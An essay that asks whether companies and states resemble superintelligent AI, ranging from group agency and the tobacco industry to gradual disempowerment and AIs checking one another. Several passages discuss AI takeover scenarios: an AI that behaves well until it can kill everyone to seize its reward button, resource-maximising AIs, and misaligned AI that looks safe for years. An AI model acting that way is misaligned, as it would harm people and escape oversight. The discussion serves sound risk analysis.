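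People can act together without forming a group agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share a goal and a plan, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead. A lifeboat service, by contrast, has crews, a budget and someone who decides whether to launch, so it can pursue its goal in situations its founders never imagined.

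None of this requires a group to be conscious. *What is it Like to be a Group Agent?* (List, 2016) tentatively argues that group agents are not. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2015) argues that materialists who accept consciousness in rabbits and in strangely built aliens should also accept it in groups whose members are spread out in space.

### Three judges and a contradiction

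An agent can't act on its beliefs unless they are reasonably consistent. A group that forms its beliefs by majority vote may end up with inconsistent ones even if each member's beliefs are consistent. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) gives the example of three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if the defendant did a certain thing and the contract forbade it.

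| | Did the defendant do it? | Did the contract forbid it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent. But if the court votes on every question, it finds that the defendant did what the contract forbade and yet isn't liable. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

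List's *Collective Wisdom* describes a similar problem in the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, simplifying an account by the political theorist Jon Elster. The Assembly had to decide whether France's parliament should have two chambers, and was split into three factions of roughly equal size. The reactionaries thought two chambers would make the regime stable, which they didn't want. The moderates also expected two chambers to bring stability, and wanted it. The radicals wanted stability but thought two chambers would undermine it. Most members therefore wanted stability and most thought two chambers would bring it, but most opposed having two chambers. The Assembly voted only on whether to have two chambers, so the contradiction never appeared in its decisions.

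Such contradictions can be common. A judge can answer the two premises in four ways. List calculates that, if all four are equally likely, a court of three contradicts itself about 9% of the time and a very large group about 25% of the time. Contradictions can be much more common when people are fairly good at judging the premises. Suppose both premises are true and each judge has a 60% chance of being right about each, independently. On average, only 36% of judges will then accept both. A court of 101 such judges reaches the right verdict about 96% of the time if it votes on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results, but almost never if it votes directly on the verdict.

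A group can avoid the contradiction, but every method has a drawback. If the three judges vote only on the premises, the court holds the defendant liable although two of them disagree. If they vote only on the verdict, the court clears the defendant, but no reason for doing so has majority support. If each finding requires more than two-thirds of the votes, the court reaches no verdict.

When questions are connected in this way, every voting rule has some drawback. List and Franz Dietrich studied rules that work for any mixture of consistent opinions, answer every question, treat all questions alike, and settle each one using only people's opinions on that question. They proved that, for connected questions, the only such rules that never produce a contradiction are those that always follow one fixed person or always reverse that person's opinion. A group without a dictator must therefore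 give up one of these conditions or risk contradicting itself. Voting on the premises, for example, gives up the last condition, because the court's verdict no longer depends only on what the judges think of the verdict.

A group's decisions can also come to contradict each other over time. A club might vote in January to freeze its fees, in February to repair the roof and in March never to borrow, and then find that it can't pay the builder. To act as an agent, the club has to keep track of its earlier decisions and sometimes accept a conclusion that most members dislike. In that sense, a group can hold a view of its own, not just that of most of its members.

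Critics point out that members also try to manipulate the result. If Judge 2 knows that the premises will decide the case, she can falsely vote that the defendant didn't do it. The court then clears the defendant, as she wants, and only Judge 3 believes its official finding on the first premise. This doesn't refute List and Pettit, since people also have conflicting motives, but it shows that treating a group as a single agent can hide the real explanation of what it does, which here includes a judge's false vote.

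### Who decides in a market?

A firm has people whose job is to make decisions on its behalf. If a new policy contradicts an old one, someone can tell the board, which can change either. Nobody has that job in a market. When tin becomes scarce, its users cut back without anyone giving an order. Hayek thought it just conceivable that a single mind with all the relevant information could have reached the same solution. That doesn't make the market such a mind, because it has no target for the use of tin, and nobody in it is responsible for noticing a missed target.

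*Is the Invisible Hand an agent?*, an essay written partly with ChatGPT, is less sure. When a government caps a price, queues form, quality falls and people make side payments, as if the market were resisting. The essay asks whether persistence, adaptation and recovery are enough for agency, and leaves the question open. These criteria seem too weak, because a river also finds a new path when something blocks the old one. A tenant who secretly pays a landlord extra is trying to get a flat, and we can explain the payment without assuming that the rental market has an aim.

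A market can't make decisions, though it is easy to confuse with the organisation that runs it, which can. For example, the company that owns the New York Stock Exchange can decide to stop trading for an afternoon.

States are agents on List's account, though often rather disunited ones. A government can keep to a treaty that an earlier government signed, even if it would never have signed the treaty itself. But the American government both warned people about smoking and supported the price of tobacco for farmers from 1964, when its Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, until 2004. Different officials had different goals, and nobody with enough power made them choose between the two policies.

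### The airliner and the Go champion

An agent can be unintelligent, so ability needs a separate test. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts that companies are far better than individuals at some things. For example, Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. A 747 has about six million parts, so thousands of people can work on different parts and then test whether they fit together.

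Yudkowsky's opposite example is a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010, when computers were still much weaker than the best human players. He thinks the company would have played little better than its strongest player and lost to the world champion. If it had hired the champion, it would only have matched the champion's level.

Asking more people for ideas helps surprisingly little. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and a company always picks the best one. The best of 10 ideas is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical idea, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of a million about 4.9. Going from a thousand ideas to a million therefore adds only about half as much as the first thousand did.

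The company also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a professional commentator took for a mistake, and went on to win the game. A committee of professionals would probably have voted against the move. An aircraft company can sometimes get round this problem by using a wind tunnel to test a wing that nobody fully understands, but it's much harder to test a merger before agreeing to it.

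Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. Governments show a similar contrast. About 400,000 people worked on the American Moon programme at its peak in the 1960s, and it met its deadline. In the same decade the American government sent half a million troops to Vietnam and never found a winning strategy. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the United States faced an opponent who adapted in Vietnam but not in landing on the Moon. But companies and states face opponents in many of their most important decisions.

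A commenter on AISafety.info's article suggests that clever organisation could remove these limits, since many human-level minds might together emulate a greater one. This is true in principle, because clerks could work through AlphaGo Zero's calculations by hand. Its smaller network needs about eight billion multiplications to evaluate a position once, so 100,000 clerks each doing one every ten seconds would take more than nine days without a break. They would also need the trained network's weights, which nobody had in 2010. The limits Yudkowsky describes therefore apply to the ways people currently know how to organise a company, not to every possible arrangement of people.

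### Mistakes that outsiders can see

Yudkowsky also applies a stricter test, efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you if you can't systematically predict its errors. Epistemic efficiency applies this to beliefs. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because if you could, so could the superintelligence, and it would correct the estimate.

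The closest everyday example is the share price of a large company. It often looks badly wrong in hindsight, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change over the next month. If people could, they would buy or sell until the opportunity disappeared.

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can't think of a better strategy for achieving its goals. A good chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player, so when it makes a move that looks foolish, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks.

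Companies lack both kinds of efficiency, and their share prices can show this. Arbital notes that a company's shares often rise as soon as it sacks its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had long thought a mistake. Suppose a firm would be worth $100 a share without a failing division and $80 with it. If investors see a 25% chance that the firm will close the division, a fair price is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 80, or $85. When the firm announces the closure, the price jumps to $100. The $85 price was correct before the announcement, even though the firm was wasting $20 a share by keeping the division.

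The mistake can last because investors who see it can't necessarily profit from correcting it. A trader who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it, which raises the price, but an investor who thinks a division should close has to persuade the board or buy enough shares to replace the board. In August 2013 Microsoft's shares rose by about 7% on the day Steve Ballmer said he would retire as chief executive, so investors evidently expected the company to do better under someone else, though few of them could have removed him.

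A company could improve its forecasts by letting staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Yudkowsky remarks that very few companies do this, perhaps because the results tend to embarrass overconfident managers. Even a good betting market would improve only forecasts, and nobody has found a comparable way to combine many people's judgement into a strategy better than any of them could devise alone.

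### Is that too high a standard?

Arbital concludes that companies aren't superintelligences because they aren't efficient. An unsigned comment on the AI Impacts article repeated this argument, and a reply pointed out that efficiency is relative. A company may be inefficient relative to a market, which draws on many more people, but efficient relative to one person. For example, a shopper probably can't tell whether a supermarket chain has ordered too much or too little milk for next Tuesday. But the same shopper may see that the chain is wrong to close the local branch, so a company can be efficient in one domain and not in another.

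A commenter on the Arbital entry raised a different objection, that efficiency would be enough to make a system extremely important but was hardly ever necessary. A machine that was cleverer than people in only some ways could still be very useful or very dangerous. The reply was that efficiency should be expected of any system with enough cognitive power, and that it is a simple way to distinguish a superintelligence from something much weaker, such as a company.

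Few minds would pass the test. Nobody plans their life so well that their friends can't see improvements. The Arbital entry says that no instrumentally efficient agents are known outside very limited domains such as noughts and crosses. An intellect could also far exceed people in nearly every domain, and so be superintelligent in the usual sense, but not be efficient because it had one bad habit that people could predict.

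People can also easily overestimate how often outsiders know better. When Apple opened its first shops in 2001, a retail consultant predicted that the company would abandon them within two years as an expensive mistake. They became some of the most profitable shops in the world. Large companies have so many critics that some are bound to be right about any given mistake, but that doesn't mean any of them could run the company better.

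A company's visible mistakes are therefore fairly weak evidence against the claim that institutions are superintelligent, but its limits at tasks like Go are stronger evidence. If a company does no better than its best member at strategy and other work that people can't easily divide, it doesn't greatly exceed human performance in nearly every domain.

### What can institutions do over decades?

One company playing one game may be too small a test. Another commenter at AI Impacts suggested comparing AI with a whole state, or with all of science over the past hundred years. Over decades, both can do things that no person could plan in detail or even follow.

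One of the clearest cases comes from algebra. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. About a hundred mathematicians, working mostly between the 1950s and 2004, proved that their list of these groups was complete. The proof takes up more than 10,000 pages across hundreds of articles. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein drew up a plan for completing it, but no one could have carried out all the steps alone.

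This achievement is harder for Yudkowsky to explain than the airliner, because a proof is a single argument whose parts depend on one another, which is closer to the kind of work he expects groups to do badly. Given enough time and a written record, a community can evidently reason further than any of its members. But this proof took half a century, and individual mathematicians still had to find each step. A community that works this slowly may be superhuman on problems it can study for a generation but still do worse than one clever person on a problem that must be solved in an afternoon.

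The community of algebraists isn't a group agent, because no office decides what algebraists believe or want. Neither science as a whole nor the world economy has such an office, even though the economy makes things far beyond the understanding of anyone in it. Companies and governments make decisions as agents, but they depend heavily on the judgement of a few people at the top. The claim that institutions are already superintelligent agents gets much of its appeal from combining the abilities of science and markets with the agency of firms and states, but no existing institution clearly has both.

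A state comes closest to being a superintelligent agent when it has a definite goal and the work can be divided among many people. In the Moon programme, the United States was an agent doing something far beyond any one person's ability. But it did this for only about a decade and in one area of engineering, whereas a superintelligence would exceed human performance in nearly every domain.

### Why institutions don't pursue one goal without limit

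The most feared kind of superintelligence would also be single-minded. The standard example is an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach, including people, into as many paperclips as possible. In theory, an agent whose choices are consistent enough acts as if it were maximising a single quantity. Arbital points out that neither companies nor the people in them meet the conditions for this result.

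The people in a company have their own interests. A manager with a $50,000 bonus at stake has little reason to risk ten years in prison to earn the company $100 million. Yudkowsky gives the example of a company that arranges the murder of a rival's chief executive. Even if the plan worked, much of the benefit would go to people who had taken none of the risk. People also will not do everything possible to preserve the company they work for. Directors often recommend a takeover that will end its independence because the buyer has offered shareholders a good price.

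Human groups also need their members' cooperation in a way that insect colonies don't. Pettit describes ants and bees as playing their parts more or less mechanically, whereas people have to go along with a group knowingly. They may do so unwillingly, as when a worker takes a job to avoid starving. But someone who acts knowingly can refuse, leak a document or work as slowly as possible.

A company faces outside limits from competitors of its own size and from suppliers, customers and governments that it can't do without. All of them consist of people who think about as fast as its own staff, so they usually have time to respond to what it does. The law also punishes managers personally, so a company willing to pay fines would still need managers willing to risk prison.

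States are harder to limit. No court can reliably enforce the law against a powerful state, and a government can conscript soldiers and shoot deserters. But the government still depends on its members. In August 1991, leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed the same week.

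## Does the record of institutions make machine superintelligence more or less worrying?

Companies and states depend on their own members, which matters when writers use institutions as evidence about AI. The comparison has led some writers to dismiss the danger of AI and others to take it more seriously, so each conclusion needs its own test.

### Corporations as slow AI

Tim Maly's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (2013) is a short blog post about an imaginary AI that people reward by pressing a button whenever it answers correctly. The AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and have the button pressed constantly. Maly thought companies had done something similar. For a long time, pursuing profit was nearly the same as improving people's lives, because companies got rich by inventing things that customers wanted. Then they became powerful enough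 to reshape the planet to suit themselves. Maly called these thoughts hasty and attached "about a million caveats", since the history of colonialism and racism makes it hard to say how much people had ever gained from private profit.

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross calls corporations very old, very slow AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress that Boing Boing (2017) publicised. He dates their arrival to between 1553 and 1844, the year a new British law let people register a company for a fee instead of needing a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Stross thinks revenue is as vital to a company, whatever it makes, as breathing is to us. A company usually earns revenue by selling something, such as beer or insurance, but sometimes it changes its surroundings so that the money comes in anyway. Carmakers, for example, lobbied for laws that favoured cars,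 and road accidents now kill about 1.25 million people a year.

Regulators made cars much safer, but Stross describes two ways regulation can fail. Officials may come from the industry they regulate, or they may act too late. By the time European websites had to warn visitors about cookies, in 2011, advertisers had other ways to track them. Stross doesn't expect a technological singularity and compares belief in it to a religion. But he thinks the law will cope even worse with fast AI than it did with corporations, which he calls slow AI.

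In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says every technology start-up would like to do the same, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly. He concludes that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

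### Is fear of AI projection?

Chiang accepts that the fears are probably genuine, but he thinks they reveal more about the people who have them than about AI. He argues that billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that is how they behaved themselves.

Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that anyone can invent an explanation like this for any belief. In his example, Einstein was a superstar who drew money away from the humanities, so he could have been projecting when he imagined stars that suck in everything around them, yet black holes exist. Alexander, a psychiatrist, also describes therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must hate the children herself, and then find out that the husband is abusing them.

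Alexander adds that the worry came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, not from Silicon Valley, and that technology billionaires took it up later. Good had described an intelligence explosion in 1965, before Musk was born.

Chiang's argument about insight is better, but his own comparison with companies weakens it. He finds it odd that an AI clever enough to outwit everyone would never step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea. Yet everyone in a company can ask that question, and Chiang says that capitalism doesn't reward them for doing so. Alexander similarly says that the people at Facebook know users value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. If a company full of people can ignore what people value, a machine could also understand human values without caring about them.

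Chiang also says that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could just as well be a kindly genie or a mathematician absorbed in abstract theorems. One commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that even an AI whose only goal was to prove theorems might use our atoms to build itself a bigger brain. Another noted that a harmless AI in one laboratory would not stop a harmful one somewhere else.

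Other commenters defended Chiang. One, komponisto, read the essay as saying that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons billionaires give for fearing AI, a claim that doesn't imply AI is safe. The essay's ending fits this reading, since Chiang asks companies to rethink how they practise capitalism. A 2021 interview quoted in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* fits it too, since he asks how much we would fear any new technology if the whole world were run like Denmark.

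But the essay also denies that the fears reflect a real threat. In 2021 Chiang went further in *The New Yorker*, arguing that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely we examine it, according to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. So although capitalism was his main subject, he also doubts the danger from AI. Those doubts may be right, but they need support from facts about AI, not from the personalities of billionaires.

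### Are corporations the real danger?

Chiang was far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligence. In *Two excellent contemporary writers*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) summarises his reasoning: AI and capitalism both pursue something that isn't quite human well-being, but capitalism exists and superintelligent AI doesn't, so only capitalism is a real danger. Häggström calls the last step a non sequitur. The risks of a technology can be worth assessing before anyone builds it.

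Arbital calls this move "derailing" if the person making it hasn't first shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. That objection doesn't apply to the more modest claim that companies harm people today and that someone with limited time or money could reasonably work on that first. But the two problems overlap, because companies are building the AI. One of Alexander's commenters argued that a less ruthless economy would make it less likely that the first very powerful AI was designed to pursue money above everything else.

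### What restrained the cigarette companies?

The American tobacco industry is a good case for studying how much harm companies can do after their own staff know about it, because lawsuits made millions of the industry's internal documents public.

In 1950, British and American studies linked smoking to lung cancer. Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company in February 1953 and reported that it tended to confirm the link. That December, the heads of the largest cigarette companies met in a New York hotel and hired a public relations firm. In January 1954 they ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, in which they promised to put people's health before every other consideration and said their products were not harmful.

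In 1963 the chief lawyer of another company, Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that selling it was the company's business. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. Americans smoked about 387 billion cigarettes in 1954 and about 640 billion in 1981, the peak year. The Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964.

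Cigarette packets carried a warning from 1966, and television and radio stopped carrying cigarette advertisements in 1971. But for four decades tobacco companies defeated or outlasted almost every smoker who sued them. In 1994 a paralegal leaked thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's documents, and states began suing to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to limit their advertising. They immediately raised the price of a packet by 45 cents. Higher taxes and bans on smoking indoors also helped reduce smoking, from 42% of American adults in 1965 to about 11% in 2023.

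People did restrain the industry, but it took almost 45 years from the newspaper advertisement to the settlement. They had that much time because cigarettes kill slowly and the companies moved no faster than the courts. They also needed an insider willing to leak documents and state governments that wanted their money back. A government may be less keen to act when it profits from the harm, and China's state-owned tobacco company makes more than 40% of the world's cigarettes.

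### Have we already learned to live with superintelligences?

Katja Grace uses the record of companies to challenge the case for alarm about AI. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she takes a standard argument that AI could destroy humanity and replaces "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them goals that exactly match humanity's, and they are much more capable than any individual. The argument therefore implies that corporations will take control of the future and make it very bad. Few people expect this, so the argument seems to prove too much.

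Grace anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, aren't clever enough and don't pursue their goals consistently enough. In that case, she says, people making the argument about AI have to mention these things and show that AI is different. That is a fair demand, and Arbital tries to meet it with a list of differences. The list includes speed, ease of copying and the possibility that a small lead becomes an enormous one. Suppose one AI project is two months ahead of the next, and its AI begins to think a thousand times faster than people. By the time the second project catches up to where the first was, the first AI has had the equivalent of about 167 years to think, a lead no company has ever had. But the list describes what a superintelligence could do, so it can't show that anyone will soon build one.

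Arbital also names several mistakes that the comparison encourages. The continuum fallacy is treating two things as alike because there is no sharp line between them. The noncentral fallacy is applying a word to an unusual case, such as "superintelligence" to a supermarket chain, and then reasoning as if the case were typical. In "reference class tennis", each side chooses the category that supports its forecast, so one compares AI to a new company and predicts lawsuits, while the other compares it to a new dominant species and predicts extinctions. Another mistake is the inference Yudkowsky accused Chollet of making, that something with a precedent must be harmless. A company may still be the closest example we have, but anyone who relies on it has to explain why it is close enough.

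Grace's choice of companies is also open to question. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the most powerful human organisations are governments, which have built nuclear arsenals and sometimes come close to using them. It presents a thought experiment about advising a second Earth where nobody has yet formed a group larger than a family. It would be a mistake to tell those people only about our experience with companies.

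The record of governments is less comforting. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Rival states have now had nuclear weapons for 77 years without fighting a nuclear war. If we treat each year as a toss of a coin of unknown bias, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 100/178, or 56%, of at least one such war in the next hundred years. The rule ignores diplomacy and deterrence, so this isn't a forecast. But it shows that 77 years without a nuclear war, whether through luck or good management, are weak evidence that the next hundred will pass without one.

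### Do misaligned institutions make misaligned AI more plausible?

Misalignment is a difference between what a powerful system pursues and what the people affected by it value. Alexander groups companies and superintelligences with other processes that each push relentlessly towards one result. Evolution favours whatever reproduces, markets favour whatever makes money, and politics favours whatever wins elections. These processes can harm people without anyone intending it.

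Maly's version adds that a misaligned goal can look harmless for a long time. Cigarette companies had the same goal before and after 1953, which was to sell more cigarettes. This had seemed to please customers and shareholders alike until evidence showed that cigarettes were killing the customers. An AI could similarly behave well for years because good behaviour happened to serve its goal, and its record would then be weak evidence about what it would do in new circumstances.

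Institutions are therefore counterexamples to the idea that a capable system will automatically pursue what is good for people. We can't infer from them how likely misaligned AI is, because a company's goals come from its owners, the law and competition, while an AI's come mostly from training. Engineers can also test an AI in thousands of situations before releasing it, which nobody can do with a company. On the other hand, the worst AI may be worse than the worst company. As Arbital points out, even tobacco companies consist entirely of people, who might object to a plan that would kill them.

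I think this is the best supported of the four conclusions, partly because it is the most limited. It makes the danger from AI more believable but doesn't establish how large that danger is.

### Who lost in earlier explosions?

Cigarette companies and nuclear-armed states are recent examples of dangerous institutions. If intelligence also exploded when our species or its cultures arose, we should ask what happened to the species and cultures that were left behind.

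Sixty thousand years ago there were several kinds of human, including Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small *Homo floresiensis*, but only ours remains. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread through Europe. Competition is an obvious possible cause, but Neanderthals also lived in small, scattered groups and faced an unstable climate. Krist Vaesen and colleagues showed in 2019 that inbreeding and chance could have wiped out such small populations without any competition. Some Neanderthals had children with modern humans, and most people outside Africa get 1 or 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

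Wild animals are a clearer case. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues (2023) estimated that all wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, roughly as much as the world's pet and stray dogs. Humans weigh about 390 million tonnes and livestock about 630 million. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues (2018) estimated that the biomass of wild land mammals is about a seventh of what it was before the extinctions of large animals, which began around 50,000 years ago.

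Researchers still argue over how much of that early loss was due to hunting and how much to climate. The human role is clearer in New Zealand. People settled there around 1300, and within about two centuries they had wiped out all nine species of moa, flightless birds that had survived every earlier change of climate. The settlers killed moa for food because the birds were easy to catch, and had no wish to exterminate them.

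The conquest of the Americas had the worst known human toll. Alexander Koch and colleagues (2019) estimated that about 60 million people lived there in 1492 and that this population fell by about 90% by 1600. Other estimates of the starting population range from under 10 million to over 100 million. Smallpox and measles killed enormous numbers for reasons unrelated to intelligence, though war and forced labour made the epidemics worse. European cleverness does not fully explain the conquest either, since most of the army that took the Aztec capital under Hernán Cortés in 1521 consisted of local allies who hated Aztec rule.

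In Tasmania, disease again caused some of the deaths, but settlers also killed people. British colonists arrived in 1803 and fought the Aboriginal population for land. By 1835 the government had moved almost all the survivors, about 200 people, to Flinders Island. Only 47 were still alive when the camp closed in 1847.

These cases give some reason for alarm. A group with much greater collective power can destroy a weaker one without intending to, because it wants the same land or food. But the causes are too mixed for us to estimate humanity's odds, and none of the losers had designed the winners or could examine them beforehand.

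Animals that are useful to humans have become far more numerous than those that aren't. Livestock now outweigh wild land mammals by about thirty to one, though many of them live in miserable conditions. But animals can also stop being useful. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Farmers weren't hostile to these animals, but stopped breeding them after buying tractors.

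### What if institutions stop needing people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over civilisation in a similar way. The argument requires only that machines become better and cheaper than people at nearly everything institutions now need people to do, not that an AI plots to seize power or suddenly becomes much more capable.

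Kulveit and colleagues believe that economies and states serve people tolerably well because people deliberately control them, through means such as voting, strikes and boycotts, and because institutions can't function without human work and cooperation. The second reason is easier to overlook because we have never seen institutions that could do without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Companies make coffee and houses because people have wages to spend on them. If machines did the work, most wages would disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

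States need taxes, soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to educate their citizens and avoid angering too many of them. Even a dictator needs police who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their autocratic governments had needed an educated workforce. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, need their citizens less. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else.

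The argument also applies to culture. Until now, an ideology that destroyed its followers died out with them, which limited how harmful it could become. If AI systems wrote, spread and acted on ideas themselves, an ideology could survive without human followers.

Each of these changes could make the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits lobbying against limits on AI. Governments could tax the companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed up this process, since a company or an army that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

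If they are right, the record of institutions is less reassuring than Grace suggests. A paralegal helped to expose the tobacco industry, an officer may have prevented a nuclear war, and a KGB unit refused to storm a parliament. A company or state run by machines would lack this check unless its designers built AI systems that would also refuse.

The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to human owners, and if they earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. This would make a few people extremely powerful, but it wouldn't disempower everyone. The leaders of a handful of states and AI companies would also have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them. The author guesses that, if AI systems are technically aligned, total human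 disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the claim that *all* people would lose power. But it shouldn't reassure most people, because someone with no job and no shares would be in much the same position whether a machine or a billionaire was in charge. Ownership also depends on a state willing to enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues think that willingness could fade.

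The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to an account in which losses of human influence lead only to further losses, while hardly anyone organises, rebels or changes course. He points out that people act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore cause a political upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the AI arrives.

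Resistance would probably work best early, while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. The cigarette case suggests it may come late. But people who lose their jobs to machines can't ignore the harm as easily as smokers, who could tell themselves that cancer would happen to someone else.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a corporate form for AI agents, also relies on politics, since people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Norway is evidence that this can be enough. It found large oil reserves in 1969, and its government has since saved about $2 trillion from oil and gas for the public. It remains one of the most democratic countries, though it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Pensioners are also an encouraging example, since most do no paid work yet they have great influence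 at elections. But they share a country with children and grandchildren who do work, and no society has yet tried to preserve democracy when almost nobody's labour is needed.

Losing relative power may not be a disaster. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett notes that groups have often lost influence as economies grew. The Industrial Revolution weakened the aristocracy, and few people regret it. But the aristocrats still had property and votes, and could get a job if their money ran out. People who lost power to machines would keep their property and votes only as long as the machines' institutions respected those rights, and they might not be able to find work.

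## Will AI add a society of minds or a single mind?

Machines could take over the work of institutions without any single machine being superintelligent, if enough of them worked together. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect roughly this in their essay of March 2026. They think the next intelligence explosion will come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Intelligence would grow as a city does, with no single mind in charge. They reject the usual picture of the singularity, in which one enormous mind improves itself until it is godlike.

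They imagine an agent that meets a hard problem, copies itself and gives each copy part of the work. A copy that gets stuck can start a smaller group of its own, and each group dissolves when it finishes. People would belong to these groups too. One person might direct many agents, or one AI might serve many people.

The forecast rests mainly on history, since Evans and colleagues think earlier intelligence explosions created new social units instead of better individual brains. Even if that were true of every earlier case, it might not hold for AI. People had to combine their minds because nobody could build a bigger brain. AI companies can enlarge a single model as well as connect several, so we can't tell from history which will work better.

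### Roles instead of correction

AI companies shape a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child and think it can't work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury must do, whoever fills those roles. AI systems would also have defined roles and rules, and would check one another. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine the risk scores that another branch of government uses.

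A company can use human feedback to train one model, and every copy inherits the result, so it doesn't have to correct a billion agents one by one. But a model that behaves well with one person may behave differently among thousands of other agents, and rules for groups might help with that.

The hope of using AIs to check AIs predates the essay. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) responds to *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book predicting that a variety of AIs would let people reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution.

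### Is there a society inside a reasoning model?

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Evans and Agüera y Arcas, argues that this working resembles a discussion among several people, and that the discussion helps the model reach the right answer.

The team gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary chat models. Another AI model searched their written reasoning for four kinds of conversational behaviour: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling different views. Even after adjusting for its greater length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of a chat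 model built from the same base, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. On one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices, including a sceptical checker.

Kim, Lai and colleagues tested whether conversation causes better answers by altering a smaller reasoning model's internal activity while it played Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4, for instance, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They had found a pattern in the model's activity that goes with words like "Oh!", which express surprise in conversation. Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

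That is a large effect, but it may have little to do with conversation itself. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern helped only about four percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its result against the target about six more times per problem. In Countdown, it helps to notice that an attempt has failed and try another, which a person working alone also does.

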